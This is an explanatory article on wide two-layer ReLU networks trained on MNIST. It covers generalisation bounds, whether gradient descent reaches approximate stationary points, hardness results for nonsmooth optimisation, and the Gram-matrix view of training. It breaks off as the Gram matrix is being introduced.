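# Over-parameterised two-layer networks: approximate stationary points, generalisation bounds and the evidence from MNIST

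## What are wide two-layer networks, and why is it surprising that they generalise?

A two-layer neural network turns an input, such as an image, into one score for each possible answer, using a single intermediate layer of simple computing units called hidden units. The number of hidden units is the network's width, written *h*. A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights (adjustable numbers) than it needs to fit its *n* training examples exactly, and the easiest way to over-parameterise it is to widen the hidden layer. Wide two-layer networks mostly still generalise, meaning they do well on new data. This is surprising because classical statistics predicts that a model with so much freedom will fit the noise in its training data and do badly on anything new. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of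 Neural Networks*, studied these networks because they behave in this respect like much deeper ones and are far easier to analyse.

### The network and its training

For an input $x$ with $d$ numbers and a choice among $c$ classes, the network computes

$$f(x) = V[Ux]_+ .$$

Here $U$ is an $h \times d$ matrix, $V$ is a $c \times h$ matrix, and $[z]_+ = \max(z,0)$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative entry with zero. Row $i$ of $U$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$, and column $i$ of $V$ holds its outgoing weights. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Practical networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each unit, but theorists usually omit biases because there are few of them compared with the other weights.

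A toy case with $d=2$, $h=3$ and $c=2$:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&3\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $Ux=(1,2,-2)$, the ReLU turns this into $(1,2,0)$, and the scores are $(3,1)$, so the prediction is class one. The third unit is off for this input, so its outgoing weight of 3 has no effect. Without the ReLU, the product $VU$ would be a single matrix and the network would be a linear classifier, whatever its width.

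Training means lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores match the correct labels. Two losses matter here. The squared loss compares the scores with a target vector $t_i$ that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, while the cross-entropy loss looks only at how far the correct class $y_i$ leads the others:

$$L_{\text{sq}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|f(x_i)-t_i\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{ce}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\sum_{j=1}^c e^{f(x_i)[j]-f(x_i)[y_i]} .$$

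If class one is correct in the toy case, the squared loss is $\tfrac12(2^2+1^2)=2.5$ and the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.13$. The squared loss is large even though the answer is right, because the score overshot its target of 1. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights keeps lowering it. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) truncated the loss at large leads so that a minimum would exist. The choice of loss matters for what follows because image classification experiments mostly use cross-entropy, whereas Du and colleagues (2018) used the squared loss in proving an early convergence theorem for wide two-layer networks.

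Let $\theta$ denote all the weights. Gradient descent repeats the step $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes SGD as the root of almost all modern optimisers. With 60,000 examples and batches of 64, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 938 steps. Many experiments add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next.

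The starting weights $U^0$ and $V^0$ are random, typically Gaussian, because hidden units that all started out identical would receive the same gradient and stay identical. A network of width 1,024 could then compute only the functions that a network of width 1 can.

### MNIST and the count of weights

The standard test bed is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey-level pixels with a label from 0 to 9, so $d=784$ and $c=10$. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed two American collections, one from Census Bureau employees and a messier one from high-school students, so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, and no writer appears in both sets.

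MNIST is an easy task by present standards. In their table of historical results, a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 12.0% of the test images wrong, a two-layer network with 300 hidden units and squared loss gets 4.7% wrong, and one with 800 units and cross-entropy gets 1.6% wrong. At an error of 1.6%, the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.13 percentage points, so a difference of that size between two widths could be noise.

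A two-layer network without biases has $h(d+c)$ weights. At $h=1{,}024$ on MNIST, that is $1{,}024\times 794 = 813{,}056$ weights, or about 13.6 per training example. This also exceeds the number of targets in the squared loss, which is 600,000 (ten per image).

### Fitting, generalising and the margin bound

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which gradient descent stops because $\nabla L(\theta)=0$. An approximate, or $\varepsilon$-, stationary point has $\|\nabla L(\theta)\|\le\varepsilon$, which is normally the most that can be guaranteed after a finite number of steps. Neither condition guarantees good performance on new data, or even a good fit to the training data. For example, when all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero, but the network gives every class the same score.

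Performance on new data needs an assumption about where the data come from. Learning theory takes the examples to be independent draws from one unknown distribution. (MNIST satisfies this only roughly, since each writer contributed many digits.) Let $L_0(f)$ be the probability that $f$ misclassifies a fresh example and $\hat L_0(f)$ the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is

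$$L_0(f)-\hat L_0(f),$$

and the error on the test set serves as an estimate of $L_0(f)$.

How could anyone bound this gap in advance? The classical tool is uniform convergence, which bounds it for every function in a class $\mathcal H$ at once. In the form that Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, use, the uniform convergence bound is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which

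$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\big|L_0(f)-\hat L_0(f)\big|\le\epsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the training set and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure. Whichever function training ends up with, its gap is then at most $\epsilon$, provided the function lies in $\mathcal H$. The price is that one badly behaved member of the class spoils the bound for all the others.

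So the size of the class matters, and Rademacher complexity is a way to measure it. Flip a fair coin $\xi_i=\pm1$ for each training input and ask how well the best function in the class can match the coins:

$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

For functions with values $\pm1$, a class with a single member scores 0 and a class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. A class of $N$ functions scores at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, so a million fixed classifiers on 60,000 examples score at most about 0.021. A class can therefore contain many functions and still score low if it cannot match arbitrary patterns.

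The last ingredient is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$\mu(f(x),y)=f(x)[y]-\max_{j\ne y}f(x)[j].$$

It is 2 in the toy case, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. The ramp loss $\ell_\gamma$ charges 1 for a margin below zero, nothing for a margin above a chosen threshold $\gamma$, and $1-\mu/\gamma$ in between. (Neyshabur and colleagues print the middle case in 2018 without the "1 −", a slip that would make the loss rise with the margin.) Write $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ for the average ramp loss on the training set. The standard margin bound is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

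$$L_0(f)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f)+2\,\mathcal R_S(\mathcal G_\gamma)+3s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathcal G_\gamma$ collects the loss functions $(x,y)\mapsto\ell_\gamma(f(x),y)$ for all $f$ in $\mathcal H$.

The error on new data is at most the sum of the margin error on the training set, a complexity term and a confidence term. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved an early version of this bound for two classes. Their constants are slightly different because their definition of the complexity includes an extra factor of 2.

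The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the full proof, which is short. Let $\Phi$ be the largest amount, over the whole class, by which the true average loss exceeds the training average. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one training example changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$, and $\Phi$ therefore stays close to its mean by McDiarmid's inequality. To bound the mean, we replace the true average with the average over a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their $i$-th examples changes nothing in expectation, and we can put a random sign $\xi_i$ in front of each difference. Separating the two samples again then bounds the mean by twice the Rademacher complexity. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the average complexity with the complexity on the actual training inputs, which is why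 the confidence term has a factor of 3.

Doubling all the entries of $V$ doubles every margin but changes no prediction, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. The complexity term accounts for this because it decreases with $\gamma$ and increases with the size of the weights that the class allows. The confidence term is not negligible. With $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ it is 0.020, which already exceeds the 1.6% test error of the 800-unit network in LeCun's table, so the bound cannot be tight on MNIST even if the complexity term were zero. The most one can hope for is a bound that is well below 1 and moves in the right direction as the width changes. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

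### The puzzle

In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues found that test error kept falling as they widened a two-layer network, even after it was wide enough to fit the training set. They shrank the MNIST images to 100 pixels and trained on 50,000 of them by SGD with momentum, without explicit regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights). A network with 32 hidden units and only 3,520 weights reached zero training error, but test error was still falling in networks with more weights than training examples. If the number of weights measured complexity, test error should have fallen at first and then risen once the network could fit the training set.

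Width can improve generalisation even when a wider network offers no better approximation to the true rule for labelling the digits. To test this, they trained a network of 4 hidden units and relabelled all the data, including the test set, with its predictions, so that even a tiny network could be exactly right. On training sets of 2,000 such images, the test error still fell as width increased. It also fell, with no significant overfitting, when they gave random labels to 5% of the examples. These were small runs, averaged over five repetitions.

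The other half of the puzzle comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the true training labels by random ones, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same networks with the same settings. The data were not MNIST but CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet. Among the networks was a two-layer one with 512 hidden units and 1,209,866 parameters, and its results on CIFAR-10 were these:

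| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing gives ten per cent accuracy. The network had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels across the architectures tested.

The margin bound is nearly useless if $\mathcal H$ is the class of everything the network can compute. A class that can match random labels has Rademacher complexity near 1. In the two-class version of the bound, the complexity enters with factor 1, so the right-hand side is at least about 1 and the bound is vacuous. The coin flips in the definition don't depend on the true labels, so the complexity is just as large for a network that learned something real. A useful bound has to work with a smaller class that contains the networks training produces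 on real data.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can match any labelling of $n$ examples, or 120,784 weights for MNIST's 60,000 training images. Their construction needs far more than 1,024 hidden units, however, so it does not show what a network of that width can memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) summarises Zhang and colleagues' experiment as low test error on the original labels and high test error on random ones. That fits the convolutional networks, which got 76% to 89% of the test images right, better than it fits the two-layer network, which got half of them wrong. On MNIST, two-layer networks misclassify a percent or two of test images, so "generalises well" is a fair description.

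None of this contradicts learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every data distribution requires a simple class of functions, but a complex class may still do well on particular data. We still need to explain why it does. The usual suggestion is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual fitted function to its error on new data.

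A recent result suggests that generalisation may depend less on the optimiser than it might seem. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers weights drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. If a smaller ReLU network of width $w$ explains the data, such a random draw still generalises, because each small network has an enormous number of near-copies inside the large one. For one hidden layer, the error rate is of order $wh/n$, times logarithms and a factor that grows with $d$ and $c$. Even on the generous assumption that 32 units explain MNIST completely, $wh/n$ alone is 0.55 at $h=1{,}024$, so the full bound is vacuous there. The bound also rises with width, while the measured error falls. Nobody could train a network this way in practice, but the result shows that a network can generalise when its weights are chosen to fit the data without any preference for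 simplicity.

Whether training finds a good fit and whether the fitted network does well on new data are separate questions, since a network trained on random labels can fit them and still be useless on new data. Du and colleagues (2018) address the first question, proving that gradient descent drives the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer network to zero. Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) address the second with a capacity bound that shrinks as the width grows, and Nagarajan and Kolter address it with a case against uniform convergence. Neither paper proves an optimisation theorem for wide networks. How the two lines of work connect is still an open question. Neyshabur and colleagues leave aside whether training finds networks of low complexity, and Lavie and colleagues note that networks often generalise even where the conditions of the convergence proofs fail.

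## Can gradient descent reach an approximate stationary point in finite time?

Gradient descent reaches an approximate stationary point in finite time if the loss is smooth, and the proof takes a few lines. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, and for non-smooth losses in general no finite number of steps is enough to guarantee this. There are weaker guarantees for cases between these two, and some of them cover ReLU networks.

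### The guarantee for a smooth loss

A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla L(\theta')-\nabla L(\theta)\|\le\beta\,\|\theta'-\theta\|\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'.$$

Integrating the gradient along the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ gives

$$L(\theta')\le L(\theta)+\langle\nabla L(\theta),\theta'-\theta\rangle+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 ,$$

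where the last term is the most that curvature can add to a straight-line forecast. Now let $\theta'$ be $\theta_{t+1}$, the point that one gradient descent step of size $\eta$ reaches from $\theta=\theta_t$. The middle term becomes $-\eta\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2$ and the last becomes $\tfrac12\beta\eta^2\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2$. With a step size $\eta\le 1/\beta$, the second cancels at most half of the first:

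$$L(\theta_{t+1})\le L(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 .$$

So at every step either the gradient is small or the loss drops by a definite amount. The loss can't drop below its infimum, $\inf L$, so large gradients must run out. Adding up the inequality over $K$ steps gives

$$\min_{t<K}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(L(\theta_0)-\inf L)}{\eta K}.$$

Gradient descent therefore reaches an $\varepsilon$-stationary point within about $2(L(\theta_0)-\inf L)/(\eta\varepsilon^2)$ steps. A ten-class network with initial scores near zero starts at a cross-entropy of about $\ln 10\approx2.3$. With $\eta=1/\beta$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs at most about $46{,}000\,\beta$ steps, each using all 60,000 MNIST images.

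The bound applies to the best of the first $K$ iterates, which need not be the last one. It holds for any width, any data and any starting point.

### A loss with no minimum

For a single weight $w$, the loss $L(w)=\ln(1+e^{-w})$ is the two-class cross-entropy on one example when the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by $w$. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and it follows $dw/dt=-L'(w)$, here starting from $w=0$. Along the flow, $dL/dt=-L'(w)^2$, so the argument above gives $\min_{t\le T}L'(w)^2\le(L(0)-\inf L)/T=\ln 2/T$, without the factor of 2.

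Since $-L'(w)=1/(1+e^w)$, the flow satisfies $(1+e^w)\,dw=dt$, and integrating from $w=0$ gives the exact path $t=w+e^w-1$. The gradient has size 0.01 when $e^w=99$, at $w\approx4.6$ and $t\approx103$.

| Gradient size | Weight $w$ | Loss | Time actually taken | Time from the general guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 10.2 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0101 | 103 | 6,930 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 1,005 | 693,000 |

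The guarantee is this loose because it has to cover the worst case, in which the gradient norm stays just above 0.01 and the loss falls by only about 0.0001 per unit of time. In the example, the gradient norm shrinks roughly like $1/t$, faster than the guaranteed rate of $1/\sqrt t$.

The gradient never reaches zero, because $1/(1+e^w)$ is positive at every finite $w$. The loss has an infimum of 0 that no weight attains. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point for logistic regression on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels perfectly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that the norm of the weights must therefore diverge for the loss to approach zero. In these linear models, the direction of the weights still converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin.

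The same holds for two-layer networks. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly, and let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the cross-entropy loss attaches to class $j$ on example $i$, that is, $e^{f(x_i)[j]}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. Scaling up the output weights $V$ changes the loss at the rate

$$\langle\nabla_V L_{\text{ce}},V\rangle=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j\ne y_i}q_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i)[y_i]-f(x_i)[j]\big).$$

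Every $q_{ij}$ is positive, and so is every lead in the brackets, because the network gets every example right. The rate is therefore strictly negative, and the gradient cannot be zero. So under cross-entropy, no network that fits the data is a stationary point. Such a network can only be approximately stationary, and multiplying $V$ by a large enough number makes the gradient as small as we like. The weights must also grow without limit for the loss to approach zero, because the loss is continuous and positive and so has a positive minimum on any closed, bounded region of weights.

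The squared loss behaves differently. A network that hits all its targets exactly has zero loss and zero gradient at finite weights.

### What smoothness asks of the activation and the weights

A network with two trained layers has no single $\beta$ that holds for all weights, so growing weights are a problem for the guarantee. This happens even in a network with one weight per layer, no activation and the loss $\tfrac12(vu-1)^2$. The second derivative with respect to $u$ is $v^2$, so at $v=100$ the curvature is 10,000 and any step size above 0.0002 makes $u$ overshoot further each time. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (2024) proves the same failure for binary cross-entropy and a purely linear network with several hidden layers. There, the gradient is Lipschitz (it changes at a bounded rate) near each point but not globally, and a family of weaker smoothness conditions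 fails as well.

The guarantee thus requires an activation whose derivative changes at a bounded rate, such as tanh, the sigmoid or softplus ($\ln(1+e^z)$). It also requires the weights to stay in a bounded region, so that a single $\beta$ is valid for the whole run. Convergence theorems for very wide networks ensure the weights stay bounded by showing that they hardly move.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, do without the second requirement. They let the step size shrink as the weights grow. For two layers it is

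$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{\rho\,\big(1+\sqrt{L(\theta_t)}\big)\big(1+\|\theta_t\|+\|\theta_t\|^2\big)},$$

where $\rho$ depends on the width, the size of the inputs and the activation. The loss then falls at every step, and $\sum_t\eta_t\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2\le 4L(\theta_0)$. What remains is to check that the step size does not shrink too fast. Because $\eta_t\le1/\|\theta_t\|^2$, one step increases $\|\theta_t\|^2$ by at most $2\sqrt{\eta_t}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|$ plus a term whose sum stays bounded. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these increases add up to at most order $\sqrt K$ after $K$ steps. The step size therefore falls no faster than $1/\sqrt K$, and the smallest squared gradient norm is of order $1/\sqrt K$. If the weights do stay bounded, the rate improves to the usual $1/K$.

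The theorem shows that the time is finite for any width, any data and any starting weights, which makes it the closest thing to a plain yes for two-layer networks. However, its bound on that time is too large to be useful. For example, suppose a network with 1,024 tanh units is trained to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, starting weights of total norm 32 and a starting loss of 0.69. The formula gives $\rho\approx4.2$ million and a first step size of about $10^{-10}$. Even if the weights never grew, the bound for reaching a gradient norm of 0.01 would be around $2\times10^{14}$ passes through the data.

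In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan kept the formula's form but replaced its constants with a tuned factor. On CIFAR-10, training with these step sizes converged faster and more stably than with constant step sizes of similar magnitude. They also trained a two-layer network with partly shared weights for 1,000 epochs, and the norm of its weights kept growing after the loss had levelled off. They interpreted this as convergence towards a stationary point at infinity.

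### What fails for ReLU

The theorem excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) shows why this matters using one unit, $f(x)=[wx+b]_+$, trained on a single example with target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Where $wx+b<0$, the output is zero, so the loss is constant at $y^2/2$ and the gradient vanishes. Just across the boundary, the gradient is close to $-y\,(x,1)$. Weights on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close while their gradients still differ by a fixed amount, so no finite smoothness constant $\beta$ exists.

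A jump of this kind can stop the gradient from ever becoming small. Take one hidden unit with incoming weight $w$, hold its outgoing weight at 1, and train on the inputs $1$ and $-1$ with the target $-1$ for both. The outputs are $[w]_+$ and $[-w]_+$, and the squared loss is

$$L(w)=\tfrac14\big((|w|+1)^2+1\big).$$

Its minimum is at $w=0$, and everywhere else its slope has size $\tfrac12(|w|+1)$, which is at least $\tfrac12$. Gradient descent with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across zero, and the gradient norm stays at least $\tfrac12$ unless an iterate lands exactly on zero.

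The gradient does not exist at the kink, so optimisation theory uses Clarke's generalised gradient. This is the set of all weighted averages of the limits that gradients approach from nearby points. In the example, the set at $w=0$ is the interval from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$. A point is stationary in Clarke's sense if this set contains zero, and $\varepsilon$-stationary if it contains a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. So $w=0$ is stationary, but nearby points are not even $\varepsilon$-stationary when $\varepsilon$ is small.

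Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020; not the Zhang and colleagues who trained networks on random labels) proved in *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* that no algorithm of the usual type avoids this problem. For any algorithm that uses function values and generalised gradients, any $\varepsilon<1$ and any number of steps, there is a function with bounded slope on which the algorithm has at most an even chance of having reached an $\varepsilon$-stationary point. The proof uses two functions that agree at every point the algorithm queries, so the run is the same on both, but their stationary points are in different places. A zigzag line with slopes of $\pm1$ shows why such pairs exist, since its turning points can be anywhere between the queries.

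Gradient descent gets *near* an $\varepsilon$-stationary point in the one-weight example, but even this is not guaranteed in general. Shamir (2020), in *Can We Find Near-Approximately-Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions?*, built a function shaped like a cone except for a narrow channel leading to a flat region. All the nearly stationary points are in the flat region. In high dimension the channel occupies a vanishing share of the space, so an algorithm that misses it gets no information about its direction. Shamir's proof covers deterministic algorithms and those that move only along combinations of past gradients.

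Kornowski and Shamir (2021), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, extended this result to every algorithm that uses only local information, including randomised ones. With $p$ weights, the chance of getting within a fixed distance of such a point in $K$ steps is at most $CKe^{-cp}$ for constants $c$ and $C$. The number of steps must therefore grow exponentially with the number of weights, and no such algorithm can do much better than an exhaustive grid search.

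One option is to smooth the kinks in the ReLU. The function $\tfrac1k\ln(1+e^{kz})$ differs from the ReLU by at most $\ln 2/k$, and its second derivative reaches $k/4$. At $k=100$ the maximum error is 0.007 and the maximum curvature is 25. A closer approximation has higher curvature, so gradient descent needs smaller steps. Each unit can be smoothed this way because the network's formula is known. Kornowski and Shamir proved that when an algorithm can only query a function, any efficient smoothing method must have a smoothness constant that grows with the dimension.

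### A weaker target that algorithms can reach

Zhang and colleagues proposed a target that is easier to hit. A point $\theta$ is $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance $\delta$ of it has norm at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min\Big\{\|g\| : g\in\operatorname{conv}\!\!\bigcup_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\delta}\!\!\partial L(\theta')\Big\}\le\varepsilon .$$

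Here $\partial L$ is the generalised gradient and "conv" means the set of all weighted averages. In the one-weight example, any $w$ within $\delta$ of zero qualifies even with $\varepsilon=0$, because the loss has slopes of both signs within $\delta$ of $w$ and some weighted average of them is zero. For a smooth loss, the new notion reduces to the old one when $\delta$ is of order $\varepsilon/\beta$.

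The algorithm computes the loss a distance $\delta$ along its current direction $m$. If the loss there is lower by more than $\delta\|m\|/4$, it moves to that point. Otherwise it picks a random point on the segment between the two, computes the gradient there and mixes it into $m$. Each move lowers the loss by more than $\delta\varepsilon/4$, so there can be only order $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ moves. Between moves, order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of mixing either find a direction that lowers the loss enough for a move or shrink $m$ below $\varepsilon$, and then the algorithm can stop. The total is of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ gradients, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of weights.

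For six years it was open whether exact gradients allow anything faster. Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, settled the matter in September 2026 by proving that essentially every gradient method needs order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ gradients in the worst case, where the best earlier lower bound was $1/\varepsilon^2$. Noise in the gradients makes no difference to this rate, although it does for smooth losses:

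| Worst-case number of gradients | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss, $\varepsilon$-stationary point | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Loss with kinks, $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary point | $1/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ | $1/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ |

With $\delta=\varepsilon=0.01$ and constants ignored, that is $10^4$ gradients for a smooth loss and $10^8$ for one with kinks. At a batch size of 64, $10^8$ steps would be over 100,000 epochs on MNIST. However, Kornowski's worst-case function has about as many variables as the lower bound has steps. At this accuracy, that is over a hundred times the 813,056 weights of a 1,024-unit network, so the theorem does not apply directly to a network of that size.

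Shamir gives a reason for caution about the weaker target, which a point can meet even when no gradient near it is small. The example is the function $(2\delta+a)\sin(\pi b/2\delta)$ of two variables $a$ and $b$. The gradients at $(0,\delta)$ and $(0,-\delta)$ are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which average to zero, so the origin is $(\delta,0)$-stationary. Yet the gradient at the origin has norm $\pi$, and every gradient within distance $\delta$ has norm at least 1.

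The rate also holds for the modified algorithm, not for plain gradient descent. Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, recall a result about the subgradient method, which is gradient descent with an element of the generalised gradient in place of the gradient. For any step sizes, starting point and number of steps $K$, there is a piecewise linear function of only two variables on which the method never reaches, in its first $K$ steps, a point where the gradients within distance 0.25 have an average shorter than 0.12.

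The known results for the plain method are asymptotic. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, showed that every limit point of SGD on a ReLU network is stationary in Clarke's sense, and that the loss values converge. Their theorem covers the squared and logistic losses and networks of any depth. The proof uses the fact that the graph of such a loss consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly, which guarantees that the loss decreases along the continuous-time version of the method.

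Two of the theorem's conditions matter in practice. The step sizes must shrink to zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, which rules out a constant step size. The weights must also stay bounded, which is impossible under cross-entropy if the loss goes to zero. The theorem therefore fits a network trained with the squared loss much better than one that classifies its training set perfectly under cross-entropy.

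### Checking whether training has arrived

An asymptotic theorem provides no stopping rule. With a smooth loss, one can compute the gradient and check whether its norm is small. At a kink, testing for approximate stationarity is a hard computational problem, partly because the generalised gradient of a sum can differ from the sum of the generalised gradients. For example, $|x|-|x|$ is zero everywhere, so its only gradient is 0, but adding the generalised gradients of the two terms at $x=0$ gives the interval from $-2$ to $2$.

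Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, proved that checking approximate Fréchet stationarity is co-NP-hard for piecewise linear functions and for the loss of a shallow convolutional network, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it on every instance unless P = NP. Fréchet stationarity is stricter than Clarke stationarity, and for piecewise linear functions it is equivalent to being a local minimum. In 2025, they proved that testing Clarke stationarity is NP-hard, both for piecewise linear functions, at any tolerance $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac12$, and for convolutional networks.

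*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, May 2026) shows that having only a few trainable weights makes stationarity testing easier only as far as brute force allows. With $p$ trainable weights and a problem description of length $M$, an exhaustive method takes time $M^{O(p)}$, and under a standard assumption no method has an exponent that grows more slowly than $p$. The assumption is that finding $k$ mutually connected vertices in a graph takes time with an exponent proportional to $k$. Ye converts the question of whether a graph contains such a group into a stationarity question about $2k$ or $2k+1$ weights. Many results of this kind used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI algorithm has since refuted, but the assumption Ye uses has not been refuted.

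These are all worst-case results. Ye's hard instances have a single training input, one trainable filter, max-pooling and a test point at which every trainable weight is zero, and Ye notes that extra regularity or other architectures may allow faster tests. The impossibility theorems concern functions that an adversary picks once the algorithm is fixed, while the loss of a two-layer network on MNIST is one particular function with a known formula. None of these results shows that this loss is hard to minimise or that its stationary points are hard to recognise. The limited experience available suggests the opposite, since even the 32-unit network that Neyshabur and colleagues trained in 2014 reached zero training error.

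For plain two-layer ReLU networks, Tian and So found a quick-to-check condition under which the unit-by-unit calculation gives exactly the right generalised gradient. Under a similar condition, they also have a stationarity test that makes no errors when the weights are close enough to a stationary point. Most experimenters never run such a test, and on MNIST they commonly stop when the loss is small.

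### What a small gradient leaves open

For the earlier loss $\tfrac12(vu-1)^2$, the gradient norm at $u=v=0.001$ is 0.0014. Gradient descent started there is already at a $0.01$-stationary point, so it meets the smooth guarantee after zero steps, with the loss still at 0.5. The nearby point $u=v=0$ is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient flow moves away from the saddle slowly at first, and $uv$ passes one half by time 7. A rule that stopped at the first small gradient would stop before any learning took place.

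Clarke stationarity is weaker still. Davis and colleagues use the function $(1-[w]_+)^2$ as an example of a loss that earlier theorems did not cover. At $w=0$ its slope is 0 on the left and $-2$ on the right, so the generalised gradient contains zero and the point is Clarke stationary, even though the loss falls from 1 to 0 as $w$ increases from 0 to 1.

Dead units are worse because gradient descent cannot change them. A hidden unit that is off for every training image receives no gradient on its incoming or outgoing weights. MNIST pixels are never negative, so if every entry of $U$ is negative, every unit is off for every image and the network gives all ten digits the same score. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the cross-entropy stays at 2.3, no better than guessing.

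A small change to the weights leaves all those entries negative and the loss unchanged. Each such setting is therefore a poor local minimum, and such minima exist at every width. A random start has practically no chance of landing in this region, but the bound on the gradient norm does not exclude it, because the gradient is zero there, just as it is at a perfect fit. Excluding it requires a further property of the loss near the starting weights that forces the loss to be small wherever the gradient is small.

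## When does a small gradient mean a small training error?

A small gradient means a small training error when the network can correct its output on each training example without undoing its corrections on the others. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix measures how easily it can do this. In a very wide two-layer network with large enough random initial weights, this eigenvalue stays away from zero throughout training, and gradient descent drives the loss to zero. If the random initial weights are small, training can stop at a stationary point with a large training error, however wide the network is.

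### The Gram matrix

Take a network with a single output. Let $u_i=f(x_i)$ be its output on the $i$-th training input and $y_i$ the target, and collect these in the vectors $u$ and $y$. For this section, the squared loss is the sum $L=\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$, which is $n$ times the average used earlier. By the chain rule, $\nabla L=\sum_i(u_i-y_i)\nabla u_i$, so

$$\|\nabla L\|^2=\sum_{i,j}(u_i-y_i)(u_j-y_j)\langle\nabla u_i,\nabla u_j\rangle=(u-y)^\top H\,(u-y),\qquad H_{ij}=\langle\nabla u_i,\nabla u_j\rangle .$$

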